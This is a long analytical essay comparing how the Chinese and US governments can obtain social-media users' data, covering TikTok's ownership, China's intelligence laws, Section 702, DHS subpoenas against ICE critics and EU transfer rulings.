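It is therefore more useful to ask whether someone between the government and the feed can refuse the government, and has a reason to, than to ask who owns the shares. A foreign company that could lose a large market may not be in that position. An employee of a domestic company sometimes is, especially where a court is receptive, as Judge Alonso was in Chicago.

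A state can also gain control over some of a company's decisions without buying it. In 2019 Russia forced Yandex, its largest technology company, to accept a new board, and state organisations appointed most of its members. According to The Moscow Times (2021), the board controlled areas such as the storage of user data and partnerships with foreign firms, so Yandex's owners needed its agreement on those subjects.

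## What user data can the Chinese and US governments obtain from a platform?

Whether anyone at a company can refuse a government matters as much for users' records as for the ranking of posts. A government needs somebody to hand over those records unless it can buy or steal them. Its legal power to get them depends on who may ask and for what purpose, whether a judge must approve, whether the company can contest or disclose the demand, and whether the demand can cover data stored in another country.

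A company can hand over only the data it keeps. When the messaging app Signal received a US grand jury subpoena in October 2026, it could supply only the dates the account was created and last connected, according to anoni.net's overview *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). A company that ranks its feed by engagement needs more data than that, so it keeps readable records of what each person watched, liked and skipped. It usually also holds phone numbers, IP addresses and private messages.

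### China's duty to assist

The Chinese statute that US officials cite most often is the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help. Article 16 also lets officials enter restricted premises, question people and read or collect files, as the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* explains.

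Soon after China's National Intelligence Law passed, Murray Scot Tanner, a specialist in Chinese law enforcement, pointed out in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017) that it never defines "intelligence". The law ties intelligence work to Xi Jinping's "comprehensive" idea of national security, which covers economic, social and cultural matters as well as military ones, so an agency would have little trouble finding a purpose that fits.

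Tanner found no provision that lets a person or company refuse a demand, and no procedure for suspending an improper one. A company could complain if an agency exceeded its powers, but perhaps only to that agency. Anyone who knows of intelligence secrets must keep them, so a company would take a serious risk by publishing a demand. One corporate security specialist worried that officers could simply turn up at a firm's Beijing office, show their badges and ask for technical help.

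Other Chinese laws impose similar duties. The Counterespionage Law of 2014 required organisations to give investigators relevant information and stated that they "may not refuse", according to China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal*. A 2023 revision widened the law's definition of espionage. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, obliges network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies.

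China's Data Security Law of 2021 comes closest to a procedural check on government access. Agencies that want data for national security or a criminal investigation must go through "strict" approval procedures, but the law does not require a judge to take part. It also forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official permission. A company with servers in China and the US could therefore face an American warrant that Chinese law forbids it to obey.

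These laws can also reach American companies. The US government's counterintelligence centre warned that they may compel Chinese nationals who work for US firms in China to help with intelligence work (NCSC, 2023). An American owner with an office in Shanghai has some of the same exposure as a Chinese owner, and the extent depends on which user data the staff there can access.

### Does article 7 reach companies abroad?

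Lawyers disagree about whether China's National Intelligence Law applies outside China, and their best-known arguments come from the dispute over Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer. In 2018 Huawei submitted an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which held that the law did not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling concluded in 2019 that the law applied to all Chinese citizens and that overseas subsidiaries "could be subject" to it. But its lawyers relied on an English translation and principles of international law, and did not try to interpret the text as a Chinese court would.

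Other scholars doubt that article 7 compels much even inside China. Gu Bin, of Beijing Foreign Studies University, argued that it authorises only defensive work. Jeremy Daum, who runs the site China Law Translate, wrote in 2024 that the drafters may never have meant to make companies gather or share information. He pointed out that the law punishes people who obstruct intelligence work but sets no penalty for failing to help. The phrase "in accordance with law" might also mean that limits in other statutes, such as China's privacy law, apply.

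The drafting history gives the narrow reading a little support. Tanner reports that the May 2017 draft listed "enterprises" among those who had to assist, and that the final version dropped the word. But the final version kept "organisations", which seems to include companies. Tanner also notes that the law never distinguishes obstruction from a failure to cooperate, a distinction Daum's argument depends on.

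For TikTok under ByteDance, I think the territorial dispute mattered less than the amount written about it suggests.

ByteDance has its headquarters and many of its engineers in Beijing. If an engineer there can open a record stored in Virginia, Chinese officials can demand it from that engineer, whether or not Chinese law applies in Virginia. The narrow reading of the law would protect users of a foreign subsidiary if nobody in China could access its systems.

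Daum concluded that companies would find a direct request from the security services hard to resist, whatever the statute means. TikTok's chief executive told Congress in 2023 that the Chinese government had never asked the company for Americans' data. Outsiders cannot check that statement, because the secrecy rules would apply to any request.

### Party committees and a 1 per cent stake

Chinese company law requires firms to accommodate party organisations such as ByteDance's Communist Party committee. The committee has no statutory power to order anyone to hand over user records. But a manager on the committee answers to the party as well as the company, and could pass on a request for data without any legal paperwork.

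The state also has a small stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. In 2021 an investment vehicle owned by state bodies bought 1 per cent of it, along with the right to appoint one of its three directors. TikTok said the stake concerned ByteDance's services inside China, such as Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, and gave the state no say over TikTok. That argument has some merit, because the state bought into a subsidiary rather than the parent, and the other two directors can outvote its appointee.

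The US government has since made a similar argument about the 19.9 per cent stake ByteDance kept in the TikTok joint venture. In *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel reasoned that a shareholder without control could not undo policies against disclosing data. That is sound as far as votes go. By the same reasoning, the 1 per cent stake gave Beijing little voting power, but Beijing did not need votes to make demands of a company based in China. A state director is more useful for learning the company's plans early.

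### What American police and prosecutors can get

In the US, the legal requirements for obtaining user data depend on the kind of record and the reason for the request. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets the rules for criminal investigations. In practice, the large platforms demand a warrant before they hand over the content of messages, so a judge must first find probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. For other records, such as logs of whom someone contacted, prosecutors can use a court order with a lower standard. For basic details, including a name, payment information and IP addresses, they need only a subpoena, which does not require a judge's approval in advance.

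A viewing history fits awkwardly into this scheme because it is not a message but can reveal more than a message can. Before 2018, the government could usually argue that people lost their constitutional protection for records they had let a company keep. The Supreme Court limited that argument in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which required a warrant for a week or more of phone-location records.

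Many federal agencies can also issue administrative subpoenas themselves. If a company refuses to comply, the agency has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena. In 2017 Twitter sued the Department of Homeland Security over a summons seeking the identity of the person behind an account critical of the administration's immigration policy, and the department withdrew the summons a day later. Companies can tell users about a demand unless a court forbids it, as US courts often do.

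The US government can obtain user data even when a platform stores it abroad. Microsoft once refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland, and the case was before the Supreme Court when Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018. The act requires a provider subject to US jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. The government still needs a warrant or other legal process, and a provider can ask a court to cancel a demand in a few cases where it conflicts with foreign law.

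The result is similar to when an engineer in Beijing has access to a server in Virginia. In both cases, the state's ability to obtain the data depends on whether it can give orders to someone who controls the data, and the server's location hardly matters.

### National security letters and Section 702

The FBI can demand some records without going to a judge by issuing a national security letter, which must concern an investigation into international terrorism or foreign spying. It can use the letter to get subscriber details and transaction records from a platform, but not the content of messages. The platform can challenge the letter in court, but the FBI can usually forbid it to tell the user.

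The FBI issued between about 8,900 and 11,200 national security letters a year from 2023 to 2025, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). Each letter contained about three requests on average. The FBI counts each email address or phone number as a separate request, so one person may account for several.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the US government collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States from American providers, without a court order for each person. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence describe the kinds of intelligence they want and the procedures they will follow, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves or rejects the package. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI then choose the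 individual targets.

In 2025 Section 702 had an estimated 349,823 targets, 20 per cent more than the year before. That was more than 570 times the 606 targets covered by the court's individual orders, which require probable cause and are what Americans might imagine when they hear that a court approves surveillance.

The court sometimes withholds approval. In February 2025 it rejected a new programme aimed at drug trafficking because the rules for handling Americans' information were too loose. It approved an amended version in April. A provider can contest an order before the court, but if it loses and still refuses to comply, the court can hold it in contempt. Yahoo fought an order under an earlier version of the surveillance programme and lost in 2008, after the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day.

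When Americans communicate with a target, their messages enter the collection, and the FBI can search for them without a warrant. It reported 7,413 such searches in 2025, compared with 119,383 in 2022. Goitein, a surveillance-law expert at the Brennan Center for Justice (2026), told Congress that the real number may be much higher because the FBI has failed to track all its searches. She also objected that a 2024 law greatly widened the range of companies the government can compel to help.

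Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. Congress extended it briefly several times and then let it lapse on 12 June, but the surveillance continues. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), existing orders remain in force until they expire, providers must still obey them, and the law still protects providers that do. The surveillance court had approved a new one-year package in March, so the Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

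After that, without a new law, the government would generally need an order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Many of today's targets would probably not qualify. In early December, Republican leaders were trying to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, according to *Congress Tries to Jam Warrantless Spying into the NDAA* (Ruddock, 2026). Ruddock adds that companies do not appear to have stopped complying after the lapse, despite warnings that they might.

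### The two systems side by side

| | China | US criminal investigations | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask? | Intelligence agencies and police | Federal, state and local authorities | FBI for letters; NSA and FBI under Section 702 |
| For what purpose? | National security, crime and "intelligence work", which the law does not define | Investigating a crime | Terrorism and spying for letters; foreign intelligence under Section 702 |
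| Must a judge approve? | No | Yes for message content; no for a subpoena | No for letters; yes for the yearly Section 702 programme, but not for each target |
| Can the company refuse or appeal? | No stated right to refuse; perhaps a complaint to the agency | Yes, in court | Yes, in court, mostly in secret |
| Can it tell the user? | Not if the request is an intelligence secret | Yes, unless a court forbids it | Rarely |
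| Does it reach data held abroad? | Disputed in law; in practice yes, if staff in China can open the data | Yes, if the company controls the data | Yes, if a provider under US jurisdiction controls the data |

The largest difference is that an American company can challenge an agency's demand for data before an independent judge, and can win. The Chinese laws have no comparable provision.

How much US law protects a user's data depends on nationality. Police generally need a warrant to read an American's private messages on Instagram. The NSA has needed only yearly approval of its surveillance programme as a whole to target a Brazilian for foreign intelligence. The reform now before Congress would require a warrant to search Americans' messages, but not the Brazilian's. For users outside both countries, the American and Chinese systems are more alike than they appear in Washington.

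### What the published numbers leave out

The big platforms publish counts of government requests for user data twice a year. Meta received about 300,000 requests worldwide in the second half of 2023, about a quarter of them from the United States. It supplied at least some data in response to nearly nine in ten of the US requests, and more than two-thirds of the US requests came with orders forbidding Meta to tell the user. Google's worldwide total first passed 100,000 in a half-year in 2020 and has grown since.

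TikTok's first report on government requests, for the first half of 2019, listed 107 from India, 79 from the United States and none from China. The lack of Chinese requests is weak evidence about Chinese access, because the report counted legal requests that governments sent to TikTok. It would not have included an employee in Beijing opening a user's record or a request that officials made to ByteDance.

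The American figures have gaps too. US law lets companies report national security demands only in broad bands, such as 0 to 499, so a company that received one demand and a company that received 400 can publish the same figure. ODNI counts the targets of Section 702 surveillance but not the people who wrote to them. Few of those people ever find out that their messages were collected. Between 2023 and 2025, the government did not notify any criminal defendant that it was using evidence from Section 702.

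The US government has also withheld at least one document that would help outsiders judge the programme, a secret opinion of the surveillance court. Senator Ron Wyden, who has read it, wrote that it details "serious abuses of Americans' rights", according to Ruddock. The legal deadline for releasing it passed in September. Outsiders still know far more about American surveillance than Chinese surveillance, because the Chinese government publishes no comparable count of its demands.

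### One European standard for both

European Union law offers an outside test because it applies the same standard to every country. A company may send Europeans' personal data abroad only if the data will have protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU.

The EU's Court of Justice applied this standard to the United States in July 2020, in a case that began with Austrian campaigner Max Schrems's complaint about Facebook. The judgment, known as *Schrems II*, struck down the agreement that thousands of companies relied on to send data across the Atlantic. The judges found that Section 702 and related programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans could not enforce their rights before an independent body. Companies could still transfer data under standard contracts, but only if they checked that the destination country's law would let the recipient honour them.

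Facebook kept using such contracts. In May 2023 the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises many American technology companies in the EU, fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion and ordered it to stop the transfers, because a contract between two parts of Meta could not restrain the NSA.

Two years later the same regulator fined TikTok €530 million, of which €485 million was for transfers to China. TikTok kept most European data on servers outside China, but staff in China could open some of it remotely, and the regulator treated that as a transfer. TikTok's own legal assessment had acknowledged that several Chinese laws, including the National Intelligence Law, diverged from European standards. The regulator found that TikTok had not shown that the data were safe from those laws. TikTok had also told the inquiry that it did not store European data on servers in China,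 but in early 2025 it discovered that it had stored some there and had to correct its evidence.

TikTok challenged the decision in court. It said that it had never received a request from the Chinese authorities for European users' data, and that the regulator had given too little weight to its new security programme. Neither fine required proof that a government had taken a particular person's records. The regulator considered what the law allowed and who could access the data, not whether the owner was friendly. The American company received the larger fine, but fines also reflect a company's revenue and how long it broke the rules, so their size is a poor guide to which country is worse.

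In 2022 President Biden signed an executive order that limited US signals intelligence to what is necessary and proportionate, and let people in approved countries file complaints, with final review by a new court. The European Commission relied on this order when it approved the EU-US Data Privacy Framework in July 2023, before Meta had to stop its transfers. The EU has no equivalent arrangement with China.

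Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. He argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies could still collect data in bulk without prior approval. The General Court dismissed his case in September 2025, and he appealed to the Court of Justice the following month. The General Court assessed American law as it stood in July 2023, so it did not decide whether later changes had weakened the safeguards.

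One such change came in January 2025, when President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews how the agencies apply the order. The board lost its quorum, but that September it still published a report finding that the agencies had updated their procedures as required. A more basic weakness is that the safeguards rest on an executive order, which any president can withdraw.

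### Routes that need no ownership

A state can also get data about a platform's users without demanding anything from the platform. The cheapest way is often to buy the data. Many apps contain advertising software that collects a phone's location and an identifying number, and data brokers gather and sell these records. Some of the data leak through the automated auctions for advertising space, in which an app sends details about the user to many potential bidders at once. Companies that lose the auction still receive the details.

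In 2023 researchers at Duke University tested how easily a foreign buyer could use this market. They bought records on US military personnel from American brokers, including names, home addresses and details of health and finances, for as little as 12 cents a record. Some of their purchases went through a web address ending in ".asia". A Chinese agency with a front company could presumably have done the same.

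Congress passed the divestiture law in a package that also banned data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China and other adversaries. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 further restricts bulk transfers. Both measures should make direct purchases harder, but a broker may not know who a buyer in a third country is acting for.

American agencies also buy user data, and neither measure stops them. An agency that buys location records can avoid the warrant that *Carpenter* would otherwise require. The House of Representatives passed a bill against such purchases in 2024, but the Senate did not. In November 2026, during the debate over Section 702, more than 25 civil society groups asked Congress to close this gap.

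Hacking is harder and riskier, but it can yield a lot of data. In 2020 the Justice Department charged four members of the Chinese military with stealing the records of about 147 million Americans from Equifax, a credit-reporting company. In 2024 US officials disclosed that hackers linked to China had entered the networks of several American phone companies. The hackers copied, among other things, information that police had sought under court orders, so a system built to give US authorities lawful access had also served a foreign government. China denied involvement in both cases.

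Brokers and thieves rarely get everything that an insider can. A broker might know that a phone was near an army base on Tuesday, but is unlikely to know every video its owner watched that evening. An employee with a password doesn't have to break in and avoid detection, as a hacker does. A sale that actually ends the old owner's access therefore removes a source of data that is detailed, easy to use and hard to detect. The Office of Legal Counsel made the narrower claim that a minority shareholder could not reverse data protections the majority had adopted. It relied on a letter from the joint venture's general counsel for its account of those protections.

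A new owner would still have to guard against its own staff misusing data. In 2014 and 2015 two employees of Twitter, an American company, used the access that came with their jobs to look up account details for Saudi Arabia, whose government wanted to identify its critics. Ahmad Abouammo received a luxury watch and at least $200,000, and a US jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as a foreign agent. Ali Alzabarah accessed thousands of accounts and fled to Saudi Arabia before prosecutors could charge him.

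## Is access by a foreign government more dangerous than access by one's own?

A government can do little with somebody's viewing history unless it has some power over that person. In his *Statement to the Privacy & Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, the law professor Eric Posner (2014) used this point to argue that the United States need not give foreigners the same privacy protection as Americans. He wrote that the US government has "coercive power over Americans, while it almost never does over foreigners".

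Posner was defending Section 702 surveillance, but a TikTok user can apply the same reasoning. Unlike the Chinese government, the US government can arrest a nurse at a veterans' hospital in Ohio, audit her taxes, fire her or deport her husband, and a record of what she watched and posted might give it a reason to.

The argument also has a political version. In *The Important, Justifiable, and Constrained Role of Nationality in Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, Swire, Woo and Desai see "special and significant risks to democracy" when a state watches its own opposition and press. Their examples include East Germany and, more recently, Russia, Turkey and Venezuela. In 1972 the US Supreme Court refused to allow warrantless surveillance in the name of "domestic security" because such a vague phrase endangered dissent. On this view, domestic surveillance also harms people who aren't being watched,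 since they lose the journalists and opponents who would have kept the government in check.

### What a foreign state could do to the country

Posner gives the example of an American analyst who reads a foreigner's email to a lover or therapist, finds nothing and deletes it. He sees hardly any harm in that, but his example doesn't cover cases where the analyst finds something worth using.

The case for fearing foreign access concerns the few people whose data would be useful to a foreign intelligence service. At the Supreme Court's TikTok hearing in January 2025, Justice Brett Kavanaugh worried that China would collect data on teenagers and people in their twenties, then use it years later to recruit or blackmail those who had joined the FBI, the CIA or the State Department. Daily Kos' *Could TikTok turn users into Chinese spies?* (2025) treated this as the most frightening question of the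 day. The court's opinion a week later also mentioned the government's fears that China would track federal employees and spy on companies. *TikTok* (2024), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, adds that TikTok data could help a state design better influence campaigns, on TikTok and elsewhere.

The nurse in Ohio also has no remedy against a foreign state. If an American agency misuses her records, she can sue it, complain to her member of Congress or vote against the government, but she has none of these options if China's Ministry of State Security misuses them. Swire and colleagues trace the difference to John Locke's idea of a social contract, in which members of a community take part in the checks that prevent tyranny and receive the community's protection in return.

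The blackmail scenario is weaker because Beijing has other sources of personal data. Schneier on Security's *Banning TikTok* lists Equifax, the Marriott hotel chain and the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency, among the organisations from which China has stolen data. The personnel agency's files covered about 21.5 million people and included background checks, which ask about debts, drug use and foreign contacts. In 2020 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told American adults it was "more likely than not that China has stolen your personal data", as quoted in The Trumpet's *NSA Spying*.

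A foreign government that has stolen a serving official's background check learns little more from a list of the videos the official watched. It may learn a good deal from such a list about a 15-year-old, who has no credit file and has never applied for a security clearance. This makes Kavanaugh's version of the argument the strongest, but it is a forecast about the 2040s that nobody can test now. No case of blackmail using TikTok data has come to light.

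### Two hunts for journalists' sources

In the summer of 2022, a ByteDance team that monitored employees' conduct was investigating who had leaked internal documents to the press. The team opened the TikTok records of Emily Baker-White, the reporter who later revealed "heating", and Cristina Criddle of the *Financial Times*. According to a summary of the *New York Times* report by the Institute of Mass Information, they obtained the IP addresses and other data of both reporters and a few people connected to them. An IP address gives a rough location, so it can suggest who has been meeting whom.

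The team did not find its leakers. Rappler reported that at least four employees in the United States and China had taken part. ByteDance admitted the access that December, and Inquirer Technology's *ByteDance finds employees obtained TikTok user data of two journalists* (2022) reported that those responsible no longer worked there. The company also removed its audit department's access to US data, according to Asian Lite's *TikTok employees inappropriately obtained data of US journalists* (2022).

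ByteDance's ownership of TikTok made the search of journalists' records possible in one sense, because the parent company's auditors could open the records of American users. But the motive was corporate, and no evidence has emerged that the Chinese government was involved. An American owner could have done the same, as Microsoft did in 2012 when it searched a blogger's Hotmail account to find out who had leaked its software. The ByteDance case matters to the foreign-state argument mainly because it showed that employees would open journalists' records for a purpose the company later called a misuse of authority. An intelligence officer with legal authority could presumably have obtained the same access.

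Governments look for leakers too. On 10 November 2026 a federal appeals court ruled unanimously against secret Justice Department orders to LinkedIn that covered 18 months, according to Raw Story's *Appeals court shreds Trump DOJ's secret bid to unmask confidential sources* (2026). The orders were part of a national security leak investigation (Tameez, *A federal appeals court blocks the DOJ from searching journalists' records*, 2026). The Justice Department could have sent its leakers to prison, a harsher penalty than the dismissal ByteDance could have imposed on its own. However, a court stopped the department, and no judge reviewed ByteDance's search before it ended.

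### Saudi agents at Twitter

Ahmad Abouammo, one of the two Twitter employees who looked up dissidents' accounts for Saudi Arabia, was a US citizen whom the company had hired in 2013 as a media partnerships manager (Ballotpedia, *Abouammo v. United States*). In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction for obstructing the investigation because prosecutors had tried him for it in the wrong state (Raymond, 2026, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*). The ruling did not affect his conviction as a foreign agent.

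A Saudi prince, Alwaleed bin Talal, owned shares in Twitter during those years, but the Saudi government got its information by paying staff.

Saudi Arabia was a foreign state to Twitter but the home state of many of the dissidents. The family of Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, an aid worker in Riyadh, believes the infiltration of Twitter exposed him as the author of an anonymous satirical account. A Saudi court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2021. He was in danger because the Saudi state could arrest him, and using an American platform did not protect him.

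### Subpoenas against critics of immigration enforcement

Whittaker (2026) reported in *Reddit resisted giving users' personal data to the U.S. government* that the US Department of Homeland Security, which includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), had issued more than 185,000 subpoenas without a judge's approval since January 2025. Only some of them concerned online critics. Frenkel and Isaac (2026), of the *New York Times*, reported that Google, Meta, Reddit and Discord had received hundreds of demands within a few months, many for the names, email addresses and phone numbers behind accounts that criticised ICE or posted its agents' locations. Officials told them that Google, Meta and Reddit had complied with some.

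One demand concerned Montco Community Watch, which posted sightings of ICE agents in a Pennsylvania county to about 10,000 followers on Facebook and Instagram. DHS sent the demand to Meta on 11 September 2025. On 3 October, Meta told the account's owner that it would hand over the data unless it received proof of a court challenge within ten days. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a challenge, and a judge heard it on 14 January. Government lawyers said the department was entitled to investigate threats to its officers. DHS withdrew the demand two days after the hearing.

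The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has often withdrawn its demands for user data, and each withdrawal keeps a judge from deciding whether the practice is legal, as Just Security points out. EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group) has published a list of known cases that includes 13 dated demands since March 2025. DHS withdrew eight, five of them after a court challenge. In three cases the company supplied the data. Google gave ICE the records of a foreign student who had attended a pro-Palestinian protest, PayPal disclosed the records of a racial justice group in Minnesota, and T-Mobile handed over data about a journalist and others on the day of the request. The real rate of disclosure is probably higher, because most of these demands become public only when somebody fights them. According to EFF, Google complied without giving the student an opportunity to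 challenge the demand.

After a Reddit user challenged one DHS summons in March 2026, the department withdrew it, and the next day Reddit received a grand jury subpoena for the same information and more, according to the user's lawyers at the Civil Liberties Defense Center (CLDC (2026)). Prosecutors normally issue these subpoenas themselves, and the proceedings are secret. Bonnie Greenberg, a former federal prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government (*DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE’s Tactics*) that in 37 years she had seen only one person try to get such a subpoena thrown out, and that person lost.

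So did the Reddit user, in June, before Chief Judge James Boasberg in Washington. But the judge paused disclosure during the appeal, according to CLDC's *What Happens When the Government Doesn’t Like Your Posts?* (2026). The case was still before the appeals court in late October, when Trujillo's *Court Should Curb Abuse of Grand Jury Subpoenas Targeting Social Media Users* (2026) described a supporting brief that the ACLU, EFF and others had filed.

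Reddit had more success when it resisted four grand jury subpoenas about posts on ICE in the first half of 2026. Prosecutors withdrew them or let them drop.

In November four users of Bluesky, X and Meta's platforms sued to stop the whole inquiry, which prosecutors call "Investigation 18". The ACLU knows of 35 subpoenas and suspects there are many more, according to its *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026). One plaintiff had written "Burn ICE to the ground", which the ACLU regards as protected speech but an investigator might call a threat. Boasberg will hear the request for an injunction on 6 January, according to ABC News' *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026).

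In March 2026, 26 Democratic members of Congress asked TikTok and nine other companies how they handled subpoenas from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026). DHS needed only jurisdiction over these companies, not shares in them. It could also reach TikTok under Chinese ownership, through the company's Californian subsidiary.

The same power reaches people outside the United States. In February 2026 DHS ordered Google to disclose the name, address, movements and browsing of a Canadian who had criticised the killing of two people by federal agents in Minneapolis. ACLU-D.C., which is suing on his behalf, says he has not entered the United States since 2015. The US government is a foreign government to him, and he is exposed to it because he has a Google account.

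### Four people with different reasons to worry

The danger to any one user depends on how likely a government is to get their records, how likely it is to use them against that person, and how bad the result would be.

**A citizen with no foreign ties.** If Wray was right, the nurse in Ohio should assume that China has some of her data, but it has almost no reason to use it. Her own government is much less likely to look at her records, but when an agency asks for a named person's data, it usually has a purpose in mind. To compare the risks using invented numbers, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that China holds her records and a one-in-a-million chance that it then uses them to harm her. Her risk from China is one in two million. If there is a one-in-10,000 chance that her own government obtains her records and a one-in-ten chance that it then acts against her, that risk is one in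 100,000, or 20 times as high. Somebody who never posts about politics could reasonably put the domestic risk far lower. China would be the greater danger only if the domestic risk were much lower or China gained a reason to care about her.

**An exile from the foreign state.** A Uyghur living in Virginia may have US citizenship and a mother in Xinjiang. Posner's argument that foreigners have their own governments to protect them fails in her case, because she fled the Chinese government. It has a motive to find out whom she talks to, and it can punish her through her mother. The harm could be very severe, and she is far more likely than the nurse to be singled out. Her citizenship protects her better against Washington than against Beijing, so it matters a great deal to her whether staff in Beijing can open her records. A change of owner would close that route, but as the Saudi case showed,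 a government that wants to find its exiles can also bribe someone.

A Honduran roofer living in Texas without legal status has nothing obvious to fear from China, but ICE can detain and deport him, and an IP address or a phone number may be enough to find him. The published subpoenas mostly concern critics, so an immigrant who posts nothing about ICE is less likely to face one. However, the foreign student whose records Google handed over had only attended a protest, at a time when the State Department was revoking students' visas. The usual defence is to go to court, and Steve Loney, an ACLU lawyer, told Frenkel and Isaac that this burden falls on the individual user. A man hiding from the government may not want to sue it, even under a false name, and he would have about ten days to find a lawyer.

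Foreign services have good reason to look for the debts, affairs and habits of an official with secret clearance, and several ways of finding them. The harm would fall on her career and on everyone her secrets protect. Her employer already knows much of this, because she disclosed it to get her clearance. Her own government becomes dangerous to her if she talks to a reporter, as the LinkedIn orders suggest. The ban on TikTok on government devices protects her only partly, because it does not cover her teenage son's phone.

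Counting person by person favours the own-state argument, because people like the nurse far outnumber officials, but it leaves out harms that people share. If a blackmailed official gives away the plans for defending a port, the nurse's family may suffer too. If ICE's critics stop posting because they fear a subpoena, she loses information about her own government. The first loss would be rarer and possibly much larger, while the second is already happening, at least to the people named in the subpoenas. No one could defend a figure for either, and much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how to weigh a rare disaster against a common abuse.

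### Do the two risks add up or trade off?

Most American users of TikTok under ByteDance faced both risks, because the Chinese and American governments could already reach their records. Moving the data to the United States therefore removes the risk of Chinese access without greatly expanding the American government's legal access. In practice, American access can still grow if the new owner collects more data, as critics of TikTok's 2026 privacy policy feared, or is less willing to refuse government requests. Reddit's four refusals show how much depends on a company's willingness to refuse, and an owner who wants favours from the government is less willing.

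Bringing data home involves a trade-off when the home state could not reach it before. China limits the sharing of data with foreign police, so an American critic of ICE whose records existed only in Beijing would be safer from DHS but more exposed to China. The nurse might consider that trade, though the Uyghur never would. A Russian dissident gains nothing from Russia's requirement, in force since 2015, that companies keep Russians' personal data on servers in Russia. Russia blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for not complying.

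Rules about who may read the data protect people from only one government at a time, since a warrant requirement does not bind Beijing and a forced sale does not restrict DHS's access. A company that never collects the data, or deletes them quickly, has less to give to either government. Schneier on Security argues for privacy law because data "has no nationality" and leaks across borders regardless of ownership rules. A contributor to a ChinaFile discussion likewise wanted national data protection rules that would also cover Chinese appliance makers and American technology companies.

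Limits on the data a platform keeps would have to be strict to prevent a government from identifying its users. The accounts of Montco Community Watch began posting in June 2025, and DHS asked Meta about them on 11 September. If Meta had deleted login addresses after 30 days, it would still have had those from the previous month, and one recent address can be enough to identify someone. Meta would also have had to do without the owner's phone number and email address. Software can rank a feed without either, since it needs only to connect a viewing history to an account.

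Limits like these, which prevent a platform from identifying ICE's critics, also prevent it from identifying traffickers. Technology company employees told Frenkel and Isaac that DHS used to reserve such subpoenas mainly for serious crimes such as child trafficking.

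## Why did US law make foreign ownership the test?

The divestiture law applies to an app based on who owns it, which was how Congress had regulated communications companies since 1912. Congress could instead have limited the data that every platform may collect and keep.

### Radio, mail and a dating app

The Radio Act of 1912 gave licences only to US citizens and US companies. In 1927 Congress also barred any company with a foreign officer or director, or with a fifth of its shares in foreign hands. The Communications Act of 1934 let regulators look past the licence holder to the parent company that controlled it. Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan set out this history in a separate opinion when the D.C. Circuit ruled on TikTok. He cited the Navy, which had wanted the 1934 rule because it feared foreigners would use stations they controlled to spy and spread "subversive propaganda". The government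 later gave much the same reasons for acting against TikTok.

None of these rules depends on what a station broadcasts. Rupert Murdoch, who was born in Australia, became a US citizen in 1985 so that he could buy American television stations. Citizenship made him eligible but presumably did not change his opinions.

US courts allow more regulation of broadcasting than of other media, so the radio rules are an imperfect precedent for an app. Srinivasan acknowledged this, but pointed out that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) also reviews foreign control of telephone and data lines. In 2021 the FCC revoked the authorisation of China Telecom's US subsidiary because a Chinese state body owned most of its parent company, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the decision. Still, a telephone company does not choose which calls to carry, so shutting one out of the US raises fewer free-speech questions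 than closing an app on which 170 million people watch and post.

*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) was the best precedent for TikTok's users. A federal law made the Post Office hold back foreign mail that officials considered "communist political propaganda" until the addressee asked for it in writing. Corliss Lamont sued after the Post Office held his copy of the *Peking Review*, a Chinese magazine. The Supreme Court struck down the law because people would hesitate to ask for something their government had condemned. Srinivasan replied that TikTok's users did not have to identify themselves to the government to receive anything. He added that people can hardly answer manipulation they haven't noticed, unlike propaganda they recognize.

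The forced sale of Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay men, was about data alone. The Chinese company Beijing Kunlun Tech bought a majority of Grindr in 2016 and the rest in 2018, without first asking CFIUS, the committee that vets foreign purchases, for a review. CFIUS later pressed Kunlun to sell, and Kunlun sold Grindr in 2020 for about $600 million. Reuters had reported that Kunlun gave engineers in Beijing access to users' private messages and HIV status. Nobody produced public evidence that the Chinese government had seen any of this data.

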